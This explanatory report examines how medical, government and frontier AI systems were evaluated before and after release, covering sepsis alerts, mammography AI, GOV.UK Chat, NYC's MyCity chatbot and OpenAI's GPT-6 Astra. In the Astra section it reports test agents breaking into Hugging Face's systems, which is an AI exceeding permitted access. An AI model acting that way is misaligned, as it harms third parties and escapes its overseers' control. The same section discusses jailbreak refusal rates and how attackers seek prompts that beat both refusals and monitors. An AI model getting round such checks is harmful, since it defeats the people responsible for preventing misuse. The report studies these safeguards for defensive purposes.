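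The AI test found 87% of cases. In earlier studies, ophthalmologists who examined patients' eyes directly found only 33%, 34% and 73% by the same grading standard. In a group of 1,000 patients, of whom 200 have the disease, an ophthalmologist who catches 73% of cases would find 73 if half the group attended. The AI test would find about 174 if everyone took it at their usual clinic. This is a strong argument for the tool, as long as the patients it flags then go to the specialist, and many were already skipping that appointment.

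The trial didn't follow patients that far. *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints* mentions a later randomised trial, ACCESS, in which a test of this kind raised the share of young people with diabetes who completed eye screening to 100%. That is evidence of a benefit in practice, but it still doesn't show that such tests save patients' sight.

An almost identical version of IDx-DR had detected 97% of cases in a laboratory dataset. The drop to 87% in the trial means that the system missed 13 cases in 100 instead of 3. Abràmoff and colleagues suggest several causes. The experts in the laboratory study graded the same images the software saw, so they couldn't count disease that those images didn't show. The trial's experts had better images than the software did. Real clinics also take worse photographs and see a less selective mix of patients.

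In April 2018, IDx-DR became the first medical AI that the FDA authorised to make a diagnosis without a clinician checking the result. According to *Artificial intelligence in retinal care*, the maker of IDx-DR accepts liability for its results and reports that more than 1,000 clinics have used it.

### A sepsis alert in hundreds of hospitals

In sepsis, the body's extreme reaction to an infection damages its own organs. Quick treatment saves lives, but the early signs are easy to miss. In 2018 Epic Systems, whose software holds the medical records of about half of all US patients, released a model that scores each patient's risk every 15 minutes. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it without waiting for independent evidence that it worked, and the FDA hadn't reviewed it.

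The first independent test came in 2021, from the University of Michigan's hospital, which was already using the model. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* covers 38,455 hospital stays between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of them. The model produced an alert in 6,971 stays, or 18%, but only 843 of these involved sepsis. It missed the other 1,709 sepsis cases, so its sensitivity was 33%. Its AUC was 0.63, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported.

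Sensitivity alone doesn't show whether an alert is useful, since doctors may have spotted the same patients already. The alert did flag 183 patients who hadn't received antibiotics in time. That is 7% of all the patients with sepsis, and it took about 38 alerts to find each one. (Some summaries describe it as 7% of the patients whom doctors had missed, which is a different and smaller group.)

Epic replied that the researchers had ignored the tuning a hospital should do before using the model. It also said that Michigan's threshold was low and suited a team that wants to check many patients, and that hospitals could see the full formula. Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients* reports these replies and adds that the threshold was within Epic's own suggested range. The objection to the threshold is weak, because a higher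 one would have reduced false alarms but missed even more cases, and changing the threshold doesn't change the AUC of 0.63. The objection about tuning is stronger, because adjusting a model to local patients can improve its AUC.

### How a model passes at home and fails elsewhere

Epic's figures and Michigan's differed partly because they defined sepsis differently. Epic identified cases from billing codes and dated the onset of sepsis to when a clinician intervened. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, explains that the model therefore learned to predict sepsis that doctors had recognised, at the time they recognised it. He says Epic's definition had little clinical value, though its analysis wasn't wrong.

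The model also used antibiotics as an input. A doctor who orders antibiotics probably suspects an infection already, so the score goes up for a patient who no longer needs an alert. This makes the model look accurate on past records but gives doctors little help with current patients. Later work at Michigan found that the model couldn't separate high-risk from low-risk patients before they were treated (University of Michigan, *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection*, 2024).

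Another reason is that hospitals treat different patients. A study of nine hospitals found that the model did worse at those with more sepsis cases, more cancer patients and more people with several illnesses at once (University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*). *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that the model's AUC ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83 across several outside studies. So one hospital's good results could be accurate and still be a poor guide to how well the model would work at another.

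The mix of patients within one hospital also changes over time. Michigan switched off the alerts in April 2020, a few weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient, because nurses reported getting too many. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* gives this kind of change as one possible reason for the high number of alerts, though many of those patients were very ill.

Epic released a new version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. It uses an international consensus definition of sepsis, and hospitals can train it further on their own records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) evaluated it on 227,091 hospital visits in four US health systems. The new version's AUC was between 0.82 and 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old version at the same sites.

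The model is clearly better, but it still needs a lot of care in use. When the researchers set the threshold to catch 60% of sepsis cases, between 13% and 26% of flagged patients had sepsis, or roughly three to seven false alarms for each real case. That threshold was a score of 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory in Atlanta. Michigan would have missed many more patients if it had used Emory's threshold.

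The model can't give reliable scores in the first hour without a blood count, so the 60% also leaves out patients who already met the criteria for sepsis by then. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan, so the alert came in time for about 42% of all cases there.

Even the improved AUC may be a little too high. The study defined sepsis partly by whether doctors had ordered cultures and antibiotics, and an alert can prompt a doctor to order both. Wong and colleagues acknowledge this, but they found no significant change in the rate of sepsis after the new version arrived, which is somewhat reassuring.

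The study wasn't designed to show whether the alerts save lives. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using the new version, and more than 100 healthcare organisations still had the old one. If a patient gets the wrong care because of faulty AI of this kind, nobody has to report it centrally, according to the Pew Charitable Trusts' *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Health Care*.

### Breast screening in Sweden

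In Sweden, two radiologists normally read every mammogram, but radiologists are in short supply. The MASAI trial tested whether AI could safely reduce their workload. According to Lund University, the software gave each mammogram a risk score that determined whether one or two radiologists would read it, and it marked suspicious areas for them. Unlike the eye test, the software left the decision to a person.

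Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to screening with AI or with the usual two readers. A planned safety check after the first 80,033 women found no sign that radiologists were catching fewer cancers with AI, and the false-positive rate was 1.5% in both groups (*Augmentation or erosion?*). In the later results, radiologists with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it, and had 44% less reading work, according to *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*.

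Finding more cancers doesn't prove that the AI group missed fewer. The main outcome was therefore the number of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening didn't find and that doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, give the results:

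| | With AI | Two readers without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The researchers had set a non-inferiority margin of 20%, meaning they would accept up to about 35 extra interval cancers per 100,000 women in exchange for the benefits of AI. The observed rate was 12% lower with AI, with a confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher, which is only just inside the margin. So the trial shows that screening with AI isn't much worse on this measure, but it doesn't establish the 12% reduction, which could easily be chance.

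This is much stronger evidence than a test on stored images. Lång, Hofvind and colleagues (2021), in *Can artificial intelligence reduce the interval cancer rate in mammography screening?*, ran an AI system on the earlier mammograms of 429 women who later had interval cancers, and radiologists checked whether it had marked the right place. A study like this can show that the software might have helped, but not how many healthy women it would have flagged, because all 429 women had cancer. It also can't show how a radiologist would have responded to the marks on a busy day. Radiologists might ignore correct marks after seeing many false ones, or look less carefully at mammograms with a low score.

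MASAI measured how radiologists and the software performed together. The researchers assigned women to the two groups at random, so any differences between the groups in age, health or other traits were due to chance. They also followed both groups to find cancers that screening had missed, which collections of old images often leave out.

The trial doesn't show how many women benefit from the extra cancers found with AI. Per 100,000 women, screening with AI found about 140 more cancers, but there were only about 21 fewer interval cancers. Most of the other 119 would either have been found at a later screening or never have caused any trouble. Finding a cancer one or more rounds earlier may help, but surgery for a cancer that would never have caused trouble is unnecessary. The European Cancer Prevention Organization's panel thinks the benefit is real because most of the extra cancers were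 small, invasive and hadn't spread to the lymph nodes. That is reasonable evidence, but some small invasive cancers grow very slowly. Later screening rounds should help to answer the question, because if AI mostly finds cancers early, fewer should turn up next time among the women screened with it.

### How long should a hospital wait?

| | Eye test | Sepsis alert (first version) | Breast screening |
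|---|---|---|---|
| Type of study | Accuracy trial in clinics, before release | Analysis of hospital records, after release | Randomised trial |
| What it showed | The system finds most disease with ordinary staff | The model missed two thirds of cases at one hospital | Screening with AI is not much worse on missed cancers, and takes less work |
| What it left open | Whether fewer people lose their sight | Whether the alerts helped patients | Whether fewer women die, and how many had needless treatment |
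| Time | About 15 months from first patient to authorisation | Independent results about 3 years after release | Nearly 5 years from first patient to main result |

A hospital that waits five years for trial evidence on the exact version it wants to buy may find that the company no longer sells it. Waiting also harms patients if the tool works. The wait was easier to justify for breast screening, because Sweden already had a good system with two readers. It would have been harder to justify for the eye test, because many patients would otherwise have had no examination.

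A hospital can get some evidence without a five-year trial by running a model silently, so that it produces scores but nobody sees the alerts, and then comparing the scores with what happened to the patients. Michigan had about 240 cases of sepsis a month, so two months of silent running would have been enough to estimate the model's sensitivity to within about 4 percentage points, and a result of 33% would have stood out. This would have caught the main problem before nurses had to respond to any false alarms, though it wouldn't have shown whether the alerts save lives.

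### Approving changes before they happen

Each of these studies applies only to the version the researchers tested. In 2023 the eye test's maker, now called Digital Diagnostics, ran another trial at eight clinics because it wanted to use a cheaper handheld camera that takes one picture per eye instead of two (*Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system*). A new trial is sensible for such a big change, but a company that retrains its software every few months can't run one each time.

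Since the end of 2022, US law has let the FDA approve some changes in advance through a predetermined change control plan. The company submits the plan together with the device. Under the FDA's guidance, it has to describe the changes it intends to make, how it will test each one and what result it must achieve, and how the changes could affect risks and benefits. If the FDA accepts the plan, the company can make those changes without applying again. Anything outside the plan may need a new application. (The EU's AI Act makes a similar allowance for planned changes to high-risk systems.)

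Under a plan for the eye test, the company might retrain the software on more images from older patients and release the new version only if it finds at least 85% of cases among 200 patients with the disease. A version with a true sensitivity of 83% would pass this test by luck about one time in four. If the company tries five such versions, each on new patients, there is about a three in four chance that at least one passes. A good plan therefore sets a minimum for the lower end of the confidence interval rather than for the estimate, and limits how often the company can try again.

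These plans suit tools with a narrow task and a measurable right answer. They work much less well for a tool built on another company's language model, because the tool's maker can't describe changes that the other company will make, and there is no fixed list of possible answers to test. In November 2024, the FDA asked its digital health advisers how to evaluate devices that use generative AI. A chatbot that takes over part of a doctor's job also raises the even more basic question of who should regulate it.

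### Prescription renewals in Utah

In the US, the FDA regulates medical devices and the states license doctors. Doctronic's system, which renews prescriptions in Utah, looks like both a device and a doctor. Zach Boyd, who runs the state's AI office, described such products as possible devices "purporting to practice medicine" and said Utah would deal with its part of the problem. The FDA said the matter was outside its remit, Becker's Hospital Review reports.

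Utah relies mostly on a contract. According to *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals*, the state has agreed not to enforce its unprofessional conduct laws against Doctronic as long as the company keeps to the agreed protections. Doctronic, which charges patients $4 per renewal, has also bought malpractice insurance that holds the system to the same standard as a physician.

Human review is supposed to shrink in stages. Doctors review the first 250 renewals in each class of drug, and then the system renews drugs in that class on its own, according to Becker's Hospital Review. This review limits the damage from an early mistake, but 250 renewals are too few to reveal a rare harm. The pilot was still in its first stage when the state published its results in May.

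Doctors agreed with 91% of the renewals that Doctronic's system recommended. This result has the same weakness as Epic's early figures for its sepsis model, because it measures agreement with clinicians rather than benefit to patients. It also lacks a comparison group. One of Doctronic's founders has called the system "infinitely safer than a human doctor", but nobody has published how often doctors would disagree with renewals signed by other doctors.

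Many doctors object to the whole idea. John Whyte, the head of the American Medical Association, warns of serious risks to patients and doctors if no physician is involved. Others have more specific worries:

- Daniel Aaron, a physician and legal scholar at the University of Utah, told Straight Arrow News, in *Paging Dr. Algorithm*, that patients often mention a headache or a rash when they come for a renewal. A clinician then has to judge whether the drug caused it.
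- Drug Topics (2026) quotes the objection that the system can't measure the blood pressure of someone who wants more lisinopril, a blood pressure drug, while a pharmacist can.
- Patients with an addiction might learn which answers get them a drug. Utah has reduced this risk by excluding controlled substances.

The blood pressure example is the most convincing, because high blood pressure usually has no symptoms and questioning the patient won't reveal it. A doctor who renews the drug after reading a short message doesn't measure it either, but may have last month's reading in the patient's file, so access to records is important. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) considers whether the pilot should depend on such access, and compares it with the information that US clinicians routinely have when they renew a prescription. That is the right comparison,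 but it would be better to measure the difference.

Utah could do this with a randomised trial that assigns patients to the AI or to the usual route. The state said at the launch that it would track how quickly people get their refills, whether they keep taking their medicine, and safety outcomes (Medical Economics, 2026), and the trial could compare these between the two groups. If 1 in 1,000 patients on the usual route came to serious harm within three months, the trial would need roughly 16,000 patients in each group to rule out a doubling of that rate with the AI. That is a large trial, but Doctronic's founders expect tens of thousands of users in the first year. A trial that measured only the days patients go without their medicine could be far smaller.

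Such a trial would be easiest to run now, while most patients in Utah still renew their prescriptions in the usual way. The state has already signed a second agreement, with Legion Health, and Doctronic is in talks with officials in Texas, Arizona and Missouri.

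## Government chatbots: when is an answer service accurate enough

A chatbot that answers questions about tax or business permits will rarely kill anyone, but it can mislead thousands of people before anyone notices. Governments that run these services usually report accuracy, the share of answers that are right, but accuracy alone is a poor guide to harm.

Suppose a chatbot answers a million questions a year and gets 2%, or 20,000, of them wrong. A tenth of these wrong answers concern something expensive, such as a tax bill, and half of the people who receive them don't notice the mistake. So 1,000 people act on a costly error. If each loses £500, they lose £500,000 a year in total.

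A second chatbot gets 10% of its answers wrong, or 100,000. But only 1% of those mistakes are expensive, and nine in ten users who receive one notice it because the answer is visibly incomplete. That leaves 100 people who act on an expensive mistake. The second chatbot makes five times as many mistakes as the first but causes a tenth of the serious damage.

Chatbots also tend to repeat their mistakes. A call centre worker who misremembers a rule misleads only their own callers, while a chatbot may give the same wrong answer to everyone who asks. If it gets one common question about a filing deadline wrong, thousands of people could miss the deadline in the same week, even though the chatbot's overall accuracy would hardly change.

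### GOV.UK Chat, from a dozen users to an app

Britain's Government Digital Service (GDS) built its first prototype of GOV.UK Chat in July 2023. The chatbot answers questions from the guidance on GOV.UK, the government's website. Software searches the site for passages related to the question, and a language model writes an answer from them, with links to the pages it used. (Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation.)

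GDS let people in gradually, which resembles the way medical developers move from small trials to larger ones:

| Date | Who could use it | How much they used it |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2023 | 1,000 invited people, after internal tests and a trial with a dozen users | 157 answered a survey |
| From November 2024 | 10,136 people, through business pages on GOV.UK | 23,838 questions |
| 2025 | 641 people with a test version of the GOV.UK app | 2,670 questions in four weeks |
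| From 26 March 2026 | Anyone with the app, without publicity | Over 15,000 questions by the official launch on 14 May |

In the 2023 pilot, nearly 70% of those surveyed found the answers useful and just under 65% were satisfied. The Government Digital Service still decided the answers weren't accurate enough for a site like GOV.UK (*The findings of our first generative AI experiment*, 2024). The system invented information in a few cases, mostly in reply to ambiguous or inappropriate questions. Some users also dismissed the risk of mistakes because they trusted the GOV.UK name.

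*Developing GOV.UK Chat* (Government Digital Service, 2026) describes how GDS then changed most of the system. The first version processed whole pages, some of which were too long for the model. The new version splits each page into sections under its headings and favours current, authoritative guidance. If a question is ambiguous, the chatbot can ask what the user means. One filter blocks inappropriate questions, and another checks each answer before the user sees it. GDS also switched from OpenAI's models to Anthropic's.

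### What "90% accurate" means

The Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) reports that the chatbot's accuracy rose from 76% in GDS's earliest benchmark to 90% in the figures it published before the release.

GDS judges the system on six criteria. Answers have to follow the guidance, address the question, get the facts right and include everything necessary. The system also has to perform consistently and say nothing that would damage the government's reputation. Each change had to improve at least one of these without making another worse.

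Subject experts grade some answers, and automated tools, including language models, grade others. *GOV.UK Chat*, the transparency record from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), lists "factual precision" and "factual recall" among the automated measures. Precision is the share of the facts in an answer that are correct, and recall is the share of the facts in an ideal answer that the chatbot included. If the ideal answer has four facts and the chatbot gives only three of them, all correctly, its precision is 100% and its recall is 75%. Leaving out the address of a form might lose the user a minute, but leaving out an exception that applies to them could lead to a penalty.

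GDS defines accuracy strictly. Assessors rate an answer as accurate only if it meets all the standards of published content, and many of the "inaccurate" answers answered only part of the question. So a 10% error rate doesn't mean that one answer in ten is dangerous. But GDS didn't say how many of the inaccurate answers could have cost somebody money, which would be a more useful figure.

The sample was also too small to rule out rare, serious errors. GDS reviewed answers to 1,338 questions within the chatbot's scope during the app pilot. If the 90% comes from that review, it is probably right to within 2 percentage points. But even if the reviewers had found no dangerous answers, the true rate could still have been as high as 0.22% under the 3/p rule, or about 2,200 dangerous answers in a million.

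The chatbot answers 88% of the questions within its scope. If 90% of those answers are accurate, then of every 100 people who ask such a question, about 79 get an accurate answer, 9 get an inaccurate one and 12 get no answer. GDS could raise the accuracy figure by having the chatbot refuse more of the hard questions, which would make it safer but less ready, because more people would get no answer.

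In the app pilot, 73% of those surveyed found the chatbot useful and 64% were satisfied, almost the same as in 2023. GDS analysed only 45 survey responses from that pilot, so the 64% could be off by about 14 points, and slow answers may have lowered satisfaction. Even so, satisfaction may well not rise with accuracy, because someone who needs to ask about a tax rule usually can't tell whether the answer is right.

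The Low Incomes Tax Reform Group (LITRG), a British group that explains tax to people on low incomes, tested the GOV.UK chatbot in May 2026. LITRG's *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026) reports that it gave a good answer about whether someone with £5,000 of bank interest needs to file a tax return. But it also answered that no capital gains tax would be due on a house given to a sister. The law generally treats such a gift as a sale at market value, so the tax on a second home that had gained £100,000 could be around £20,000.

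Another tester said they had a pension of £33,000 and asked whether they had to pay back their winter heating payment. The chatbot began with a confident no, which is correct only if other income doesn't take the person above £35,000. It advised them to check only later in its answer. LITRG found that the chatbot was less than 90% accurate on tax, though it stresses that its sample was much smaller than GDS's.

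### The standard GDS applied in the end

GDS gave several reasons for the release. Users said the chatbot saved them time. Its accuracy was in line with industry benchmarks, and it beat widely used consumer chatbots on questions about government. Its filters had also stopped all 508 attempts to trick it into an inappropriate reply. By the 3/p rule, up to about 1 attempt in 170 might still succeed, and more if attackers learn from their failures.

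GDS had not announced any of these as a pass mark beforehand. In 2024 it measured the answers against what people expect of GOV.UK, and in 2026 it compared them with other chatbots, which is an easier test. There is a case for the change, since no developer has reached 100% and people who don't use the official chatbot may well ask a worse one. Rees, in *UK tax authority plans digital ambassadors to counter AI misinformation*, describes how AI summaries gave businesses wrong deadlines for value-added tax after picking up an error that had spread from one website. But GDS's case would have been stronger if it had said in advance what accuracy it needed and set a separate limit for serious errors.

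The GOV.UK app had 563,000 registered users in May 2026. In August, the Government Digital Service (GDS) still called the app's chatbot experimental in *Designing GOV.UK Chat for the GOV.UK app* (2026). According to its *GOV.UK app*, GDS plans by March 2027 to show users the start of each answer while the model is still writing the rest. A filter currently checks each answer before anyone sees it, so GDS will have to redesign some of its safeguards and test them again.

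### MyCity in New York

New York City launched a chatbot for business owners in autumn 2023 as part of MyCity, an overhaul of its online services. The chatbot was open to anyone and ran on Microsoft's AI service. The city promised "trusted information" from more than 2,000 web pages.

In March 2024, journalists at The Markup and THE CITY asked New York City's chatbot some basic legal questions. The Markup's *NYC’s AI Chatbot Tells Businesses to Break the Law* (2024) reports that the chatbot said bosses could take workers' tips and landlords could turn tenants away because of their source of income. It also told businesses they could refuse cash, a practice the city had banned in 2020. Allen, a Reuters reporter, adds that it said employers didn't have to give employees notice of schedule changes.

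These mistakes could harm people who never used the chatbot. A restaurant owner who acted on the answer about tips would break the law, and the waiters who lost the money would have had no chance to read the warning on the website.

Mayor Eric Adams admitted that the chatbot was "wrong in some areas" but kept it online. One of his advisers compared it to MapQuest in its early days, an online map service that later improved. A spokesperson for the city's technology office called it a "clearly marked pilot beta product" and pointed to its disclaimers, according to TechRadar's *A New York business chatbot is sending out some particularly bad information*.

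Calling a chatbot a pilot is a reasonable defence if few people can use it, somebody checks the answers, and the results determine what happens next. MyCity's chatbot was open to the public, and the technology office later told auditors it had no plans to move the chatbot out of beta testing. The same objection applies less strongly to GDS, which calls its chatbot experimental but offers it to everyone with the app.

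The city strengthened the warning on the page to tell visitors not to use the answers as legal or professional advice. The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active* (2024) reports that when a reporter asked the chatbot whether it was suitable for professional business advice, it said yes. The city also corrected some answers and seemed to narrow the range of questions the chatbot would take. In March 2025, the city expanded the chatbot to cover city services in general.

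New York City's technology office told the city's auditors that the chatbot's accuracy was consistently above 95%. The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* (December 2025) recalculates the figure from the number of questions people asked and gets 84.8% to 92.7% for August 2025. The office had also excluded from its calculation responses it marked as having "Room for Improvement".

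The auditors and the office also disagreed about users' opinions. Users asked more than 2,200 questions in July and August 2025, but only 70 responses got a thumbs up or down, and 50 of those were negative. The auditors reported this as 71% negative, while the office put negative feedback at around 2.25% of all responses. Neither figure measures how satisfied users were, because people with a complaint are more likely to leave a rating, and those who left none may still have received a wrong answer.

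The auditors also asked the same questions twice. The chatbot refused to answer a question about business trash the first time but answered it in detail the second, and writing "nyc" instead of "NYC" could change its response. The office had recorded no inconsistent responses in its weekly report for August.

The city ended the project to save money. In January 2026 the new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, faced a $12 billion budget gap and named the chatbot as a possible saving. He called it "functionally unusable" and said it cost around half a million dollars, according to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026). By 4 February the city had taken it down and posted a note saying the beta test had ended.

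### Two chatbots with similar scores

The auditors' accuracy range for New York's chatbot includes GDS's 90%, yet one government closed its chatbot and the other opened its own to the public a few weeks later. The scores aren't really comparable, because GDS counted incomplete answers as inaccurate, while New York left weak answers out of its calculation. To know which chatbot was better, an outsider would need the same experts to grade both on similar questions.

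GDS made its decision much more carefully than New York did. It used written criteria, held the chatbot back after the first pilot, and brought in specialists from the tax authority to score answers. New York's technology office gave the auditors a one-page summary of a 2023 test, without enough detail to show whether anyone had checked for wrong or inconsistent answers. The city had a written standard for speed, an average page response of under three seconds, but the audit mentions no limit for wrong answers.

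Both governments mostly evaluated their own chatbots, though. Britain's AI Security Institute tested GOV.UK Chat's resistance to misuse, but GDS was responsible for the accuracy figures. In both countries, outsiders found and published wrong answers after the launch. LITRG's test needed only some ordinary tax questions and people who knew the answers, so either government could have paid for a similar test before launch.

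Both also relied on disclaimers. The Government Digital Service found that some users thought answers from GOV.UK couldn't be wrong, or that they would spot any mistake themselves (*How we're designing GOV.UK Chat*, 2024). It responded by explaining to new users that the model can state false information confidently, and by putting links under each answer. This is better than small print, but it can't replace accuracy. Users are exposed to errors unless they check the answers, and checking everything loses much of the time saved, because the chatbot answers in about 11 seconds and reading the guidance properly may take several minutes. The links still help users find the right page among 80,000.

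Whether 90% is good enough also depends on what people would do without the chatbot. According to DSIT, GDS found the chatbot faster and easier than browsing GOV.UK and about as good as the site's search. That comparison covers speed and ease, not how often people got the right answer. Someone who would otherwise give up may gain a lot from a chatbot that is right nine times in ten, but someone who would have phoned a well-trained adviser could be worse off.

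The government hopes the chatbot will replace phone calls. *AI chatbot fully integrated into GOV.UK app* (Trendall, 2026) reports that some government call centres take around 100,000 calls a day and that up to half concern questions the chatbot could handle. During its quiet first seven weeks, the chatbot took about 300 questions a day. Before the chatbot takes over many of those calls, GDS could put the same few hundred questions to it and to call centre staff, and have experts grade the answers without knowing which came from the chatbot.

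### The US government's minimum practices

US federal agencies have written rules for some uses of AI. In April 2025 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees agencies for the White House, issued memorandum M-25-21. OMB's *Memo 25-21* tells agencies to apply minimum practices to "high-impact" AI. The main duties, with a tool that screens benefit claims as an example, are:

- Pre-deployment testing. The agency could run the tool on old claims for which staff already know the right decision.
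- Impact assessment. It works out whom the tool could harm and how, for instance by rejecting people whose records are incomplete.
- Monitoring. After release it watches for harmful effects, such as a jump in rejections after a software update.
- Human oversight. Staff need training, and a person has to be able to step in.

According to JD Supra's *White House Unveils Updated AI Guidelines for Federal Agencies*, an agency can waive a requirement but must track its waivers, report them to OMB and disclose them publicly. *Trump Administration Revamps Guidance on Federal Use and Procurement of AI* quotes the memo as saying that an agency must "safely discontinue" using a high-impact tool that doesn't comply. If the tool screens every claim, the agency needs staff or an older system ready to take over, since switching it off overnight could leave people without their payments.

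These practices bind federal agencies, not cities, but applying them would have exposed MyCity's problems early. However, they don't set a minimum accuracy, so an agency could test a chatbot, find that it was right 85% of the time and still release it.

They may not cover answer services. AI is high-impact if its output is "a principal basis for decisions or actions" with a significant effect on rights or safety, according to the definition quoted in Akin's *OMB Issues Memorandum on Accelerating Federal Use of AI*. An agency could argue that a chatbot only summarises guidance and makes no decisions, which is how DSIT describes GOV.UK Chat. That argument would be weak for a chatbot like MyCity's, because an employer who asks whether they may keep workers' tips is about to make a decision with legal effects.

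The federal government launched a public chatbot on America.gov on 29 September 2026. At first it contradicted President Trump's false claim to have won the 2020 election. It soon stopped answering some political questions, which led to speculation that the administration had interfered, according to The Straits Times' *US government's new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026). Whatever the reason, the results of a launch-day test would already have been out of date. A test that counted only wrong answers would also have missed the change, because it wouldn't have counted refusals.

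Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to apply the practices to their high-impact tools or stop using those tools. FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done. Some had met the requirements, others had reclassified tools or still had steps to finish, and a few seemed to have missed the deadline entirely.

Reclassifying a tool can be legitimate if the agency labelled it wrongly the first time. It is also the easiest way to comply, because a tool that no longer counts as high-impact needs none of the minimum practices. The agencies that were still finishing their work had less excuse, since the rule required them to switch off non-compliant tools in the meantime unless they had a waiver.

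## Frontier models: OpenAI's decisions on GPT-6 Astra and its successor

The companies that build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI, write and apply their own rules for releasing them. Many have published a safety framework, a company policy for handling the most severe risks. Under a typical framework, the company tests what a new model can do and must add safeguards if the model passes a certain level of dangerous capability, such as helping a novice make a known biological weapon. Senior staff then decide whether the remaining risk is low enough.

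OpenAI's 2026 decisions on GPT-6 Astra show how a developer judges whether a model is ready and safe enough to deploy, because the company published a lot of its evidence, including some that counts against it.

### "Sufficiently minimized"

OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* defines two levels of capability. A High model could "amplify existing pathways to severe harm", and a Critical one could "introduce unprecedented new pathways to severe harm". Under the release standard in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company won't deploy High models "until the associated risks that they pose are sufficiently minimized". A Critical model must have safeguards that meet this standard during development too, even if OpenAI doesn't plan to release it.

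OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior staff, reviews the safeguards and makes a recommendation, and the company's leadership decides. The framework allows the board to reverse that decision, but nobody outside the company has a veto.

The standard doesn't include a number. "Minimized" suggests that OpenAI should keep reducing the risk, as British nuclear operators must, but "sufficiently" lets it stop at some unspecified point. British operators at least have to compare the cost of the next safeguard with its benefit, and they also have a limit on risk that they must meet whatever the cost.

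In cybersecurity, a model reaches the Critical capability level if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected, critical systems and build working attacks on them without human help. It also reaches that level if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets, given only a broad goal.

### From "cannot rule out" to Critical

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra was Critical. It had reached this conclusion the night before, after a few days of test results. It paused internal work on Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security rules and began monitoring everything the model did as an agent, including in training and tests.

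OpenAI had reason to be careful because in July its agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while taking a cybersecurity test. Astra wasn't involved, but OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks afterwards. It delayed certain larger training runs for future versions of Astra for longer, and restarted the largest on 28 August.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) followed on 1 September and designated Astra as Critical, the first model to reach that level. The most important evidence came from OpenAI's own security experts. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document published with the model, they asked Astra to break into a widely used browser and an operating system, and supervised it without giving it any ideas. Astra had a working attack on the browser after 29 hours, but the experts then realised that their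 copy lacked some of the protections in the public version. Astra needed another 12 hours to break into the official release. It broke into the operating system in less than 12 hours.

Standard benchmarks were less useful. Astra scored 100% on one of them, but OpenAI suspected the model had learned about some of the flaws during training, so it built a second test from 20 flaws that became public later. Astra still did much better on that test than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

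An outside security company, Irregular, got a more mixed result. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges, compared with 34 for Sol, but it solved none of the seven in the top category. Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

OpenAI was right to choose the higher level, though there is some room to argue because the definition refers to "many" hardened systems and OpenAI's main evidence comes from two. A model that fails a test may succeed with better instructions or more time, so tests can only show the least it can do. Wrongly choosing the lower level could also do much more harm. It could put a powerful hacking tool on the market with safeguards meant for a weaker one, while wrongly calling Astra Critical would make customers wait a few weeks longer and get more refusals.

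### Can the safeguards stop an attacker?

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September. The company's president called the model a "generational leap" and said he personally believed that OpenAI had reached artificial general intelligence, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). The ordinary version refuses advanced cyber work. OpenAI lets a small group of testers use more of the model's cyber capabilities, and plans to extend this access to vetted defenders through its Daybreak Blue programme.

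The restriction makes a large difference. When OpenAI asked Astra to build demonstration attacks, which defenders use to check whether a flaw is serious, the ordinary version completed 2.4% of the tasks and the Daybreak Blue version completed 92%. Safety therefore depends a lot on how well OpenAI vets the people it gives access to, and on whether they keep their accounts secure.

For everyone else, the first safeguard is the model's own refusals. OpenAI tested Astra with jailbreaks, which are prompts that attackers could use to trick a model into helping them. Astra refused 91.5% of the cyber jailbreaks (95% interval: 88.4% to 94.4%), compared with 59% for Sol. These prompts were unusually hard because OpenAI had designed them to beat earlier models, and it switched off the other safeguards for the test.

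Suppose a separate monitor misses 5% (an invented figure) of the harmful answers that the model gives. If the two layers fail independently, an attack gets through 0.085 × 0.05 of the time, or about once in 235 attempts. But attackers look for prompts that beat both layers at once, so the true rate could be much higher. This is the same problem as with the two shutdown systems at Sizewell. OpenAI tries to reduce it, at least for biology, by training the refusals separately from the monitors.

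Four private companies also attacked Astra's safeguards, with more information about why their attempts failed than an ordinary user would get. None found a jailbreak that was serious by OpenAI's criteria. OpenAI's own automated searches did find new jailbreaks that got Astra to give some help with attacks, and OpenAI says it has put mitigations in place.

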